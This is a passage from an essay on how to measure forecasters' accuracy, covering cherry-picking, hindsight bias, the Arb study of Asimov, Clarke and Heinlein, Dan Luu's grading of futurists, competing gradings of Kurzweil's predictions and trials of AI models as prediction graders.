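A community that was right 5% of the time will look more accurate than one that was right half the time if admirers choose which of the first community's predictions to count and critics choose which of the second's.

Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't correct the bias. Ten times as many predictions, remembered with the same bias, would give 1,000 hits and 800 misses, which is still a 56% hit rate. Readers also can't calculate the true rate, because nobody knows k, how many times more likely people are to remember a hit than a miss. A remembered rate of 56% could come from a true rate of 56% if k is 1, 20% if k is 5, or 11% if k is 10.

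### Who does the selecting

Predictors have the strongest motive to cherry-pick. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded a number of well-known futurists in 2022, found that almost all of them made many predictions and then counted only the ones that came true. He points out that someone with a 4% hit rate can still advertise 20 successes after making 500 predictions. One of his examples is Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends. In a 2015 book, Dixon listed trends behind the success of his *Futurewise* (1998), such as cheaper digital technology and the spread of mobile devices, but left out his forecast that most new wealth would come from firms of 20 or fewer people, mostly family-owned.

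Predictors can also change their predictions after publishing them. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) said at the start that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Luu recounts that Ehrlich later changed this to the 1970s and 1980s, so anyone who uses a later edition will be grading a different prediction. A sampling frame of books therefore has to specify which printing of each book is used.

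A community's admirers usually start from an invention and search backwards for somebody who described it. In the comments on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post on how past futurists did, one reader complains that futurists failed to foresee home computers and the web. Another answers with Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", a 1946 magazine story with networked home computers and something like a search engine. Leinster's story is impressive, but another reader objects that the magazines printed so much varied science fiction that one could find a plausible match for almost any invention. Counting the story as a success for futurism applies the any-member rule again, with every writer for the pulp magazines as a member.

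Critics search for embarrassing predictions in the same way, though few disclose it as openly as in the essay on Yudkowsky, which labels its own examples cherry-picked. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft is still notorious for saying the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share. Hardly anyone has a reason to quote any sensible remarks other executives made about phones that year.

Some selection is unintentional, because most of what people say about the future is lost. Around 1900 a French company commissioned a set of cards showing life in the year 2000, but never put them on sale. They are famous now largely because the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published a surviving set in 1986. Readers can see that the artists drew flying firemen, but not what other people at the time expected. It is often hard to guess whether these losses raise or lower a hit rate, since people keep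 old documents both because they seem absurd and because they seem prescient.

### What a cherry-picked list can prove

A biased sample is still good evidence that certain things happened. Ehrlich later maintained that he and his wife had never made "predictions", but a single page of the first edition is enough to refute him, however that page was found.

A list of twelve failed predictions, each with a quotation and a date, proves that the predictor was wrong at least twelve times, but it doesn't show what share of their predictions failed. The minimum is 80% if they made 15 predictions in all, but only 4% if they made 300. Critics who publish the list without the total leave readers to guess how many predictions there were.

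A selective list can also show how a particular mistake came about. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have a huge number of them at home. Luu uses this to show that someone can extrapolate a trend roughly correctly and still misjudge its consequences. The explanation holds however often Dixon made the mistake. But showing that futurists usually go wrong this way would require a proper sample, because that is a claim about frequency.

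*Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression that the "elite common sense" of any period almost always greatly underestimates what technology will be able to do, while futurists judge this better but expect everything too soon. This impression deserves some weight because it comes from someone who had tracked down many old predictions and read histories of invention. But it is hard to check, because there is no list of what that person read. The post says that a systematic survey would be nice but expensive.

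### Misremembering one's own forecasts

Even when no prediction is left out, a record can look better than it should because people misremember what they predicted. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and six months later, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given and to say which events they thought had happened.

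If the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had, and if they believed it had not happened, a lower one. The distortion was larger after several months than after two weeks. The students had little reason to lie, since the researchers still had their original answers.

Even a modest shift of this kind can change a score considerably. If someone gave an event a 40% chance, saw it happen and now remembers saying 60%, their squared error on the question falls from 0.36 to 0.16. If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", the false memory also turns a miss into a hit. A scorer who interviews community members about their past expectations will therefore overestimate the community's accuracy, even if every member is honest and no prediction is missing. Career choices and published articles are safer evidence in this one respect,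 because faulty memory can't change them.

### Three science fiction writers

The best protection against cherry-picking is to fix the sampling frame before anyone knows what results it will produce. Two 2022 projects tried to do this for old technology predictions and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to a common objection to his view that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The objection, which he credits to the economist Tyler Cowen, is that past thinkers may have been bad at predicting the future, and that a fair test must not select people who are famous for having been right. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about technology with reasonable care but were famous for something else. He vaguely remembered that science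 fiction had a "Big Three", looked the phrase up, and found three names: Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He briefly searched for their predictions to see whether they were relevant before choosing the three, and he says he didn't try and discard any other group.

Karnofsky then worked with Arb Research, a small consultancy, which collected digital copies of as much of the three writers' nonfiction as it could find. The 475 files covered about a third of what they had published. Arb searched them for predictions with pattern-matching software and by hand, and graded the predictions with help from hired contractors. The project left out all fiction and any prediction unrelated to technology. Karnofsky's tables also leave out the few predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of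 the same writer's dated predictions.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the percentages that leave out the ambiguous cases. He thought Asimov's record was quite impressive, Clarke's was solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's was bad. He concluded that the three together could be called "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He admitted that no clear benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one, and linked to the full set of predictions so that readers could disagree. Arb reached a similar verdict. Gavin Leech (2022) wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance report* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

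Arb's sample is much better than a collection of famous quotations, but it has weaknesses. Arb found only the third of Asimov's nonfiction that somebody had digitized, and people may be more likely to digitize books that have aged well. If the missing two-thirds contained predictions at the same density, but only 30% of them were right, his overall rate would be about 35% instead of 44%. The hundreds of predictions the project graded also come from just three people, and Clarke made 71% of them, so a pooled percentage would mostly reflect his record.

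The choice of writers may also be less neutral than Karnofsky hoped. Readers decide over decades which science fiction becomes classic, and they are less likely to favor a novel whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous. The Big Three may therefore owe part of their status to plausible guesses. Asimov was also known to the public as a commentator on the future, and newspapers commissioned forecasts from him. But the effect of plausibility on fame is probably weak, because Heinlein stayed famous despite a very poor prediction record.

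Even when a sample of predictions is chosen fairly, readers can cherry-pick from the results. Karnofsky reports separate figures for predictions about what technology could do, as opposed to its economic or cultural effects. Asimov was right on 44% of the 52 predictions with clear verdicts overall, and on 73% of the 15 about what technology could do. The strictest filter keeps only those that were also difficult and tied to a date, and he was right on five of these six. Karnofsky presents all these figures together, but someone who quoted only the last one, 83%, would mislead readers even though the number is accurate and the sample was carefully built.

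Hindsight can also lower a forecaster's score, whereas selective memory among admirers raises it. A person searching an archive may dismiss a correct prediction because its old vocabulary sounds silly, or overlook it because it now sounds too ordinary to be a prediction. Leech recalls that he often smirked at a claim from the 1950s and then realized that it was "actually true under a different name". His example is Asimov's forecast that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works.

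### The futurists on Wikipedia's list

Luu wanted to find out which methods of prediction work, so he needed predictors chosen by someone else. He used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He says he didn't read earlier assessments of prediction methods until he had graded the predictions and written 98% of his essay, so that they wouldn't influence him.

Luu left out six people on the list. For the artist Laurie Anderson, he could find little except song lyrics that supposedly foretold the attacks of September 11. Stephen Hawking's statements were mostly too far-off to grade and more like advice. Luu couldn't easily find any predictions in English by Thorkil Kristensen, and he judged John Zerzan to be more a political advocate than a forecaster. The other two weren't notable enough to have their own Wikipedia pages. Luu published these reasons, and none of them depends on whether the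 person was right.

| Futurist | What Luu examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |
| Gerard O'Neill | two books from the early 1980s | about 0%, but few were due |
| Buckminster Fuller | one interview | no hits, too few to rate |
| Jacque Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | no hits among those due |
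| John Naisbitt | part of *Megatrends* | too vague to score |
| Alvin Toffler | *Future Shock* (1970) | mostly too vague to score |

Luu concluded that every futurist in the sample had a poor record. He blamed their habit of applying one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to everything with only a "cocktail party" understanding of the subject.

The frame determined whom Luu would grade but not which of their statements, so he improvised for each person. For Kaku, he read from the first page and stopped somewhere in the middle, which kept him from hunting for blunders. For Kurzweil, he used the Wikipedia page that an admirer had cited as proof of 86% accuracy. This fairly tested the admirer's claim, but Wikipedia's editors had chosen which predictions to include. By Luu's account, the page omitted Kurzweil's failed forecast of unbounded life expectancy by 2011. It also omitted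 his 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which came true in 1997.

Luu started with 14 people but gave a firm hit rate to only three, so most of his original list didn't affect any percentage. The other 11 include Naisbitt, whose general picture of the future Luu considered better than that of anyone else in the sample except possibly Dixon. Vague writers therefore avoid both low and high scores. A scorer can avoid some of these losses by choosing documents instead of people. In an earlier project, Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents by governments, industry groups and strategic analysis firms, all with forecasts at least ten years ahead, and asked Bryce Space and Technology to analyze at least 400 of the forecasts. But the selection then depends on whoever picks the documents.

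The people on Luu's list may not be typical, even though they were chosen independently of accuracy. They became known as futurists, and if Hanson is right about what the press rewards, some of them did so by saying extreme things. Luu's results are therefore much stronger evidence about famous futurists than about the subscribers to a mailing list or the staff of a research group.

### Accurate predictors picked from memory

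Nobody on Wikipedia's list did well, so Luu chose successful predictors for comparison from memory, which he calls a "non-independent source which introduces quite a few potential biases". He chose the programmer Steve Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan, and the leaders of Microsoft from about 1990 to 1997. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 for a set of predictions from 2004. Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu didn't give Microsoft's leaders a numerical score because their internal memos lacked dates, but he found their vision of the internet uncannily accurate.

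Luu concludes that people with a deep knowledge of their subject predict better. This is plausible, but his comparison can't establish it, because he remembered Yegge and Bill Gates for having been right. Experts who knew just as much and were wrong would not have come to mind in a search for accurate predictors. Luu himself gives the counterexample of Ballmer, who dismissed the iPhone even though he and his colleagues had information as good as Microsoft's leaders had a decade earlier. Deep knowledge would have looked much less useful in a sample of Microsoft's leaders from 2007.

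Which statements can be counted also depends on which sources survive. The Microsoft memos became public because of the legal case against the company. Luu thinks Microsoft's rivals were led less well, and he may be right, but nobody has released a comparable set of their memos.

Luu's defense is stronger for Yegge than for the others. Luu noticed that Yegge seemed accurate and then watched him continue to be accurate, so he can't have picked Yegge because of the later successes. The standard way to avoid cherry-picking is to test a forecaster on predictions made after he was selected. Luu also argues that Yegge was often right for the reasons he gave, which is harder to do by luck than naming the right outcome.

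Caplan's perfect score involves another kind of selection, because he chooses which bets to accept and mostly takes the safe side against people with wild opinions. The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Luu quotes, credits him with good judgment about "what pitches to swing at". Caplan commits himself before the outcome is known and reports all the bets, so this isn't cherry-picking, but his success rate describes only the questions he selected. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and the United Kingdom left 30 days after that date.

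### Luu's objections and the replies

Luu criticized the Arb study at length, especially Karnofsky's reading of it, and complains that Karnofsky repeatedly rounds up. Excluding "ambiguous or near miss" predictions raises the rates, and Luu thinks only the ambiguous ones should be excluded, because a near miss is still a miss. Arb put both in one category, so the exact effect is unknown. Counting all of them as misses gives the lower rates in the last column of the table above. Luu acknowledges that the three writers would still score well above his futurists.

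Karnofsky's prose slightly favors the writers. He says Asimov got "about half" of his predictions right, when the table gives 44%, and Heinlein closer to 35%, when it gives 32%. Arb was still revising some scores after Karnofsky drafted the post, which may explain part of the difference.

Luu's more basic objection is that Arb marked some statements "unambiguously right" that he wouldn't have counted as predictions. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sports less interesting. Another said that society "may well" use computers to foster creativity, and a third expected the effects of pollution to become more apparent. In his own study, Luu dropped every statement that something "may" happen, because no event could prove it false. If many of Arb's hits are like these, the writers' true hit rate is lower than the table shows. However, Luu gives only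 a few examples and no count, so his list, like any selective list, can show that Arb included some dubious items but not that they were common. Arb invited such criticism by offering $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed as a result.

One commenter on *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu's essay, was at first annoyed that Luu accused futurists of being too certain but refused to grade any statement in which they expressed doubt. On reflection, the commenter accepted this rule because a "may" is less useful to a scorer than a flat assertion or a probability. The rule still affects what the percentages mean. Kaku hedged quite a few of his predictions, so his 3% describes only the ones he was confident enough to state flatly.

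*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, the reply to Luu, defends a different part of Karnofsky's case. Karnofsky had cited a project in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019. Luu objected that the volunteers had skipped questions as they chose, so a total of all their ratings gives extra weight to the predictions that more people rated. The reply accepts this description of the method, but finds the same results after removing the nine volunteers who had left substantial gaps. The results depend far more on how one combines the ratings. Between 3 and 14 of the 105 predictions count as "true", depending on whether one uses the mean, median or mode.

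The gap between the two studies, roughly 30 to 50% against 3 to 10%, is so large that none of these disputes seems likely to explain it alone. The studies covered different people and used different rules for which statements to include and how strictly to grade them. If the scorers swapped lists, with Luu grading Asimov and Arb grading Kaku, we would learn how much of the gap comes from the predictors and how much from the scorers.

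### Using AI models to find the predictions

This work is slow, which is one reason there is so little of it. The Arb study took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (January 2025), Jonny Spicer of Sage, which builds forecasting tools, tested whether AI models could do the rest. He gave the models an Asimov article from the *Toronto Star* and asked them to extract every technology-related prediction and score each one on Arb's scale.

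Arb had found 14 predictions in the article, and the model found 15. Spicer used another model call to compare the lists, and matched ten of Arb's 14 with predictions on the model's list. Seven of the ten received the same score. All of the model's predictions corresponded to one of Arb's, because the model had split some of Arb's vaguer items into several specific ones. It missed two predictions about birth rates, perhaps because they didn't seem technological. It also missed a space station and a return to the Moon "in force", which Spicer thinks it had merged with other statements about space.

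The counts were less stable than the summary suggests. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article across repeated runs, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. A newer model, o1, found 12 to 17. The number of predictions is the denominator of the hit rate, so missing some can change the score. If an article contains 17 predictions and six are right, a run that finds only six of the 17 could give a hit rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

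Spicer reports one run that he considered representative, after adjusting the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. Agreement might well be lower on an article he hadn't used for tuning. The sample is also so small that agreement on seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Luu would have excluded some of the statements Arb included, so a model that disagrees with Arb could be making a mistake or matching Luu's judgment.

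A second trial had a similar problem. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* used o3-mini to extract the predictions for 2022 and 2023 from a 2021 scenario about the future of AI, and reports that models seem promising at this task. The model read the text in short chunks, then went through it again to look for anything it had missed. This procedure was chosen from several because it gave the number of predictions closest to a human's count, but a similar count doesn't show that the model and the human picked the same predictions.

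These models are now well out of date, and a larger experiment has used a later one. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) took all 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015 from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He had GPT-5.1 read the 930 articles and their comment threads, research what had happened since, and grade the commenters from A+ to F. The run cost about $58 and took roughly an hour. He then ranked the commenters by average grade.

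Karpathy's selection method is the closest of these to what a scorer of a loose community needs. He chose the month because it was exactly ten years earlier, without knowing what the comments said, and he included every front-page discussion in it. The same procedure would work on the Extropians' archive, with the months chosen at random.

Within each discussion, though, the model could still choose which statements to grade. The instructions asked it to name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments and to grade "specific people", but not to list every prediction first. The grades don't show how many statements the model considered, or whether it passed over the dull ones. Karpathy reports no comparison with human graders. His ranking also rewards luck, since it covers only one month and the people at the top of a long list are there partly because they had a good month. Grading the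 same people on their comments from January 2016 would show how much of their lead was skill.

If a forecaster publishes a complete list of predictions in advance, later scorers don't have to search for them. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. It made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. As in a tournament, misses can't be left out of the score, but here the forecasters choose the questions and grade their own predictions.

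## What counts as a hit: vague wording and the grader's discretion

Even with a complete and fairly chosen list of predictions, someone has to decide which ones came true before calculating a hit rate. That decision is easy when a prediction is worded precisely, but vague wording leaves it to the discretion of the grader, who usually knows what happened and often has an opinion of the forecaster.

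### Four gaps in a prediction

A prediction can be vague because it lacks a date, a threshold (how much or how well), a scope (whether a thing must be invented, on sale or in common use) or a probability. Suppose someone wrote in 1990, "Telephones will translate conversations between people who speak different languages," and two graders check it at the end of 2009. An iPhone app that translated spoken Spanish and English had come out that October.

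Because the prediction has no date, one grader can accept the app while the other argues that a reader in 1990 would have expected it within ten years. They can also disagree about quality because there is no threshold, and the app might cope with a restaurant order but not a contract negotiation. The scope is missing too, so the first grader can point out that the app is on sale, and the second can reply that most people have never used one. Even if they agree that the prediction failed, they can disagree about how badly, because it has no stated probability. A forecaster who was 55% sure has a squared error of 0.30, and one who was 95% sure has an error of 0.90.

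If a prediction's date, threshold and scope can each be read two ways, the prediction has eight possible readings. A grader who chooses among them after seeing the outcome can often reach whichever verdict they prefer.

### Ray Kurzweil grades himself

Several people have scored overlapping sets of predictions by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, which makes them a good test of how much the grader matters. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%, which is the figure his admirers quote.

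Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true in the next year or two, so the 12 he graded this way were still forecasts when he counted them toward his record. One was that computers with high-resolution displays would range from the size of rings and pins up to a thin book. He cited small music players, a wrist computer and a jacket with a display in the sleeve as evidence, but he gave no example of a computer the size of a ring.

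Kurzweil defends near misses with a story about the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. He has bet that a computer will pass by 2029. In a film he made, it fails that year and passes in 2033. He argues that his vision would still be correct in that case, because his critics think success is centuries away, if it ever comes. This is a reasonable defense of his general picture, compared with theirs, but it is less useful to anyone who has to act on the dates. Kurzweil himself says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

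He also gives words such as "common" and "used" their weakest meaning. The science journalist John Rennie shows the problem with this in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, it was already true when he spoke, since smartphones and pocket computers had been on sale for years. A forecaster can't get credit for foresight under a reading that was already true when the prediction was made.

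Even the number of predictions is open to dispute. IEEE Spectrum reports that in January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94%, in his top two categories. By October he counted 147, and the number below those categories had risen from six to 20. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009 and later split them into 172 statements.

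Splitting a prediction into parts can change the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is a miss if scored as one prediction, but a miss and a hit if scored as two. One of Armstrong's volunteers complained of having to mark the second part "true" although it seemed trivial.

### What outside graders found

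Armstrong began with a trial run on ten of the predictions, chosen at random. He found five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and couldn't classify the other. Since one person's judgment is unreliable, he recruited volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine of them graded the 172 statements on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Of their 531 verdicts, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher, with corresponding figures of 30% and 57%.

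The instructions appear in a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. Armstrong extended the deadline to 2011 because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. He told the volunteers to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and to ask how a reader in 1999 would have understood a statement and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. He also told them not to penalize trivial statements, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

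Seven years later he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. This time he asked the volunteers to hold Kurzweil to the stated year and use their intuition about ambiguous words (Armstrong 2020, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*). The results were much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

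Luu graded even more harshly, taking each prediction on the Wikipedia list as written and counting four hits among 59, or 7%. Including some arguable cases would make it seven out of 62, or 11%.

| | Kurzweil | Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | Luu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A year or two late is "essentially correct" | Two years' grace | The stated year | The stated year |
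| Ambiguous words | Usually the weakest meaning | What a reader in 1999 would have understood | The grader's intuition | Literal meaning, or left out if too vague |
| Partly right | "Partially correct", not in the 86% | "Weakly true" or "weakly false" | "Weakly true" or "weakly false" | Usually a miss |
| Fully right | 78% | 27% | 12% | 7% |
| With some partial credit | 86% | 42% | 24% | 11% |

One professional does defend Kurzweil's grades. Andy Hines, a futurist who has graded his own work in a similar way, wrote in *More on technological forecasting accuracy* that one could quibble with a few of them but that they were "essentially sound". More than a decade before 2025, Hines had rated 66% of his own forecasts for that year correct and another 22% essentially correct. The two most generous graders in this dispute are both futurists who also gave themselves high marks.

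### Three predictions under three rubrics

The table below applies three rubrics, or sets of grading rules, to predictions for 2009. Verdicts in brackets are what a grader's rules imply, and the grader gave the rest. Armstrong's two verdicts come from his trial run.

| Prediction | Kurzweil | Armstrong | Luu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing as computer parts communicate wirelessly | Correct | Weakly true | Miss |
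| Most text comes from speech recognition | Partially correct | False | (Miss) |
| People use computer displays built into eyeglasses | Correct | (False, or true but trivial) | Miss |

The first dispute is about how many cables had to disappear. Kurzweil points out that he wrote that cables were disappearing, not that they had gone. Armstrong saw plenty of cables in his office but accepted that wireless parts had spread. Luu answers that even in 2022 cables hadn't come close to disappearing. Because the prediction has no threshold, all three could agree on how many cables there were in 2009 and still disagree about the grade.

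Kurzweil's second prediction sets a threshold, "the majority of text", which leaves less room for disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. He concedes that speech recognition didn't produce the majority of text, but gives himself partial credit because a dictation app had become popular on the iPhone in December 2009. The prediction also said that people would still use keyboards and that software would transcribe speech more accurately than human typists. A grader who split it into three statements could count the one about keyboards as a hit.

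The eyeglasses prediction leaves unclear how widely the displays would be used. Kurzweil counts it as correct because some people did wear them, including American soldiers. Luu repeats Rennie's objection, replying that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. Two conscientious graders could follow Armstrong's written instructions and give opposite verdicts. If "used" means that at least somebody uses the displays, the prediction is trivial but true, and graders don't mark it down for being trivial. If a reader in 1999 would have pictured ordinary people wearing them, it is false.

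### Where the gap comes from

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% are 79 percentage points apart. The other gradings allow a rough estimate of what lies between them.

| Step | Hit rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own figure | 86% | |
| Remove his "essentially correct" predictions | 78% | −8 |
| Use the verdicts of Armstrong's volunteers for 2009, counting only "true" | 27% | −51 |
| Switch to a list with Luu's mix of dates | 18% | −9 |
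| Use Luu's verdicts | 7% | −11 |

The 18% figure is an estimate, calculated as a weighted average of two rates. About three-fifths of the entries on Luu's list are predictions for 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers called 12% of the statements for that year true. The other two-fifths have earlier dates, and the calculation assumes that the volunteers would call 27% of them true, the same rate as for 2009.

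By this calculation, the different lists explain about nine points, partial credit for near misses about eight, and stricter grading about 62. These figures are approximate. Some of the nine points are due to stricter grading, because only the 2009 exercise allowed two years' grace. Partial credit also seems more important in the volunteers' results, where adding "weakly true" raises the 2009 rate by 15 points. Some of the last 11 points may reflect which predictions Wikipedia's editors chose or how they shortened them.

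Even so, most of the gap appears when outsiders replace Kurzweil as the grader of the same chapter. The deadline can't explain it, since the volunteers allowed him about as much extra time as he allowed himself. Ordinary variation between panels can't explain it either, since Armstrong's two groups had nearly the same instructions and the share of predictions they graded true or weakly true differed by only 12 percentage points.

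The outsiders could still have been wrong. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that graders may not know about the newest products, while Kurzweil may think technologies are more widespread than they are. One dispute that can be checked is over three-dimensional computer chips, which stack circuits vertically. Kurzweil had predicted that they would be in common use by 2009. In January 2010, IEEE Spectrum reports, he defended this by saying that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. Rennie answered that they were a niche product, citing a market survey's forecast that they would reach about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. In October, Kurzweil claimed only that most chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices were three-dimensional, but he still graded the prediction correct. The evidence supports the outsiders in this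 case, but nobody has checked the other disputed predictions in the same way.

### Buckminster Fuller and Bitcoin

If a statement is vague enough, admirers can read into it a successful prediction that nobody made. Buckminster Fuller, the designer who popularized the geodesic dome, told an interviewer that the world would one day have a realistic system of accounting for wealth, based on energy. Some people now credit him with foreseeing Bitcoin, because creating new coins takes a lot of electricity.

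Luu went back to the interview. Fuller had argued that energy can't be destroyed, so wealth measured in energy would never deteriorate or get lost. He also argued that wealth could only increase, since every experiment teaches people something, and that the new accounting would make the entire world successful. Bitcoin has none of these properties, and matches Fuller's description in little more than the words "wealth" and "energy". Its price can collapse, and owners who lose their passwords lose their coins. A coin doesn't measure energy either, since the amount of electricity needed to create one varies enormously.

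A reader who took Fuller seriously at the time would have had no reason to expect a digital currency in particular. National accounts in kilowatt-hours, money backed by oil, or a market in pollution permits would have fit his words at least as well. As with the any-member rule, each additional way to be right raises the chance of a hit. If ten developments could each have counted as a fulfillment, and each had an independent 20% chance of happening, Fuller had an 89% chance of getting credit for at least one.

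Armstrong's rubric guards against this by having graders ask whether people could have foreseen the event from the words, not whether the words fit the event afterwards. *Assessing Kurzweil* gives the example "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems to describe the attacks of September 11, 2001, but could equally refer to the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. Under Armstrong's rule, Fuller gets no credit for Bitcoin.

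### Using several graders

The simplest remedy for self-grading is to have other people grade the predictions. A panel, like the one that graded Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts, is better than a single critic, but its members can share a bias. Luu objects that Armstrong drew his graders heavily from the forum LessWrong, whose readers Luu doesn't consider reliable judges. Armstrong's graders also knew that the predictions were Kurzweil's, so admiration or dislike of him could affect their grades.

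A reader of Armstrong's trial run proposed hiring graders who don't know the source, and giving some of them reversed predictions. One group would judge "cables are disappearing" and another "cables are not disappearing". If 60% of the first group and 70% of the second agreed with their statement, the total of 130%, rather than 100%, would show that people tend to accept whatever they read. Hiding the source completely is hard when the futurist is famous, because graders may recognize the predictions or look them up.

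Publishing the reasons for each grade also helps readers check it. Kurzweil's self-assessment is very generous, but he explains each grade, so readers can see that he cites no actual ring as evidence for his prediction of ring-sized computers. Armstrong's volunteers commented on only about a quarter of their grades, and he didn't publish those comments, so readers can't tell whether a volunteer who marked a statement false read it strictly or hadn't heard of the relevant product.

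A scorer should also report how much the graders agreed, for example by giving the standard deviation of their grades, which is the typical distance from the average. On Armstrong's five-point scale it is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when half say "true" and the other half "false". For the 2019 statements it averaged 0.97. The volunteers were unanimous on only five of the 105, all of which they graded false. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, over whether computing had become so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", a phrase that sets no clear threshold.

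For plain hit-or-miss verdicts, the percentage of agreement can mislead. Two graders who each hand out hits at random to 10% of predictions will agree 82% of the time, mostly on misses. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 90% of the predictions, and 0.82 is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, well short of the 1 that marks perfect agreement. A high kappa doesn't rule out a bias that the graders share. Two admirers of Kurzweil, for example, might agree on almost everything because both grade him generously.

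The result also depends on how the scorer combines the grades. Averaging them, as Luu did, leaves only three of the 2019 statements closest to "true", but it pulls disputed statements toward the middle from both ends. Only 32 statements (30%) come out as "false", although 52% of the individual verdicts were "false".

### Strict and lenient scores

Reporting a strict score and a lenient one together shows how much the result depends on the grader. Luu gave Steve Yegge a strict score of 4.5 out of nine, which rises to between seven and eight if broadly right answers count. Yegge thought that readers discussing Luu's review had been too generous, and he gave himself a lower score than Luu had. Reporting both scores also prevents unfair comparisons. Yegge does better than Kurzweil on either standard, but comparing Yegge's lenient score of about 80% with Kurzweil's strict 7% would greatly exaggerate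 the difference.

A grader can also be strict about a forecaster's reasons. Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that people who cared about their data would back it up online. He reasoned that copying a hard disk would take thousands of floppy disks, which ignored the larger portable disks and tapes already on sale. Luu gave credit for correct predictions even when the reasoning was wrong, and notes that stricter grading would have lowered the futurists' scores. Ignoring the reasons is fair for measuring how often someone was right, but the stricter score is more useful for judging whether the forecaster's method will work again.

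Forecasters can prevent some of these disputes. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with the labels "no earlier than" and "by", sometimes using both to set a window. Five years later, Brooks (2023) could mark 14 of them accurate in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* without arguing about what "soon" had meant. Where forecasters haven't done this, graders may have to supply the missing detail. Armstrong and Sotala assigned a single date to each of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive. This made the predictions comparable, but the graders had added some of the precision. Dates close only one of the four gaps, since a forecaster can give an exact year for something nobody can measure.

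### Leaving out what nobody can grade

Luu leaves out the vaguest statements. The objection is that this rewards vagueness. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions, of which ten are clear and true, ten are clear and false, and 80 are too vague to grade. With the vague ones excluded, their hit rate is 50%. A second forecaster who makes 100 clear predictions and gets 40 right scores only 40%, despite having told people far more about the future and taken far more risk of being caught in a mistake.

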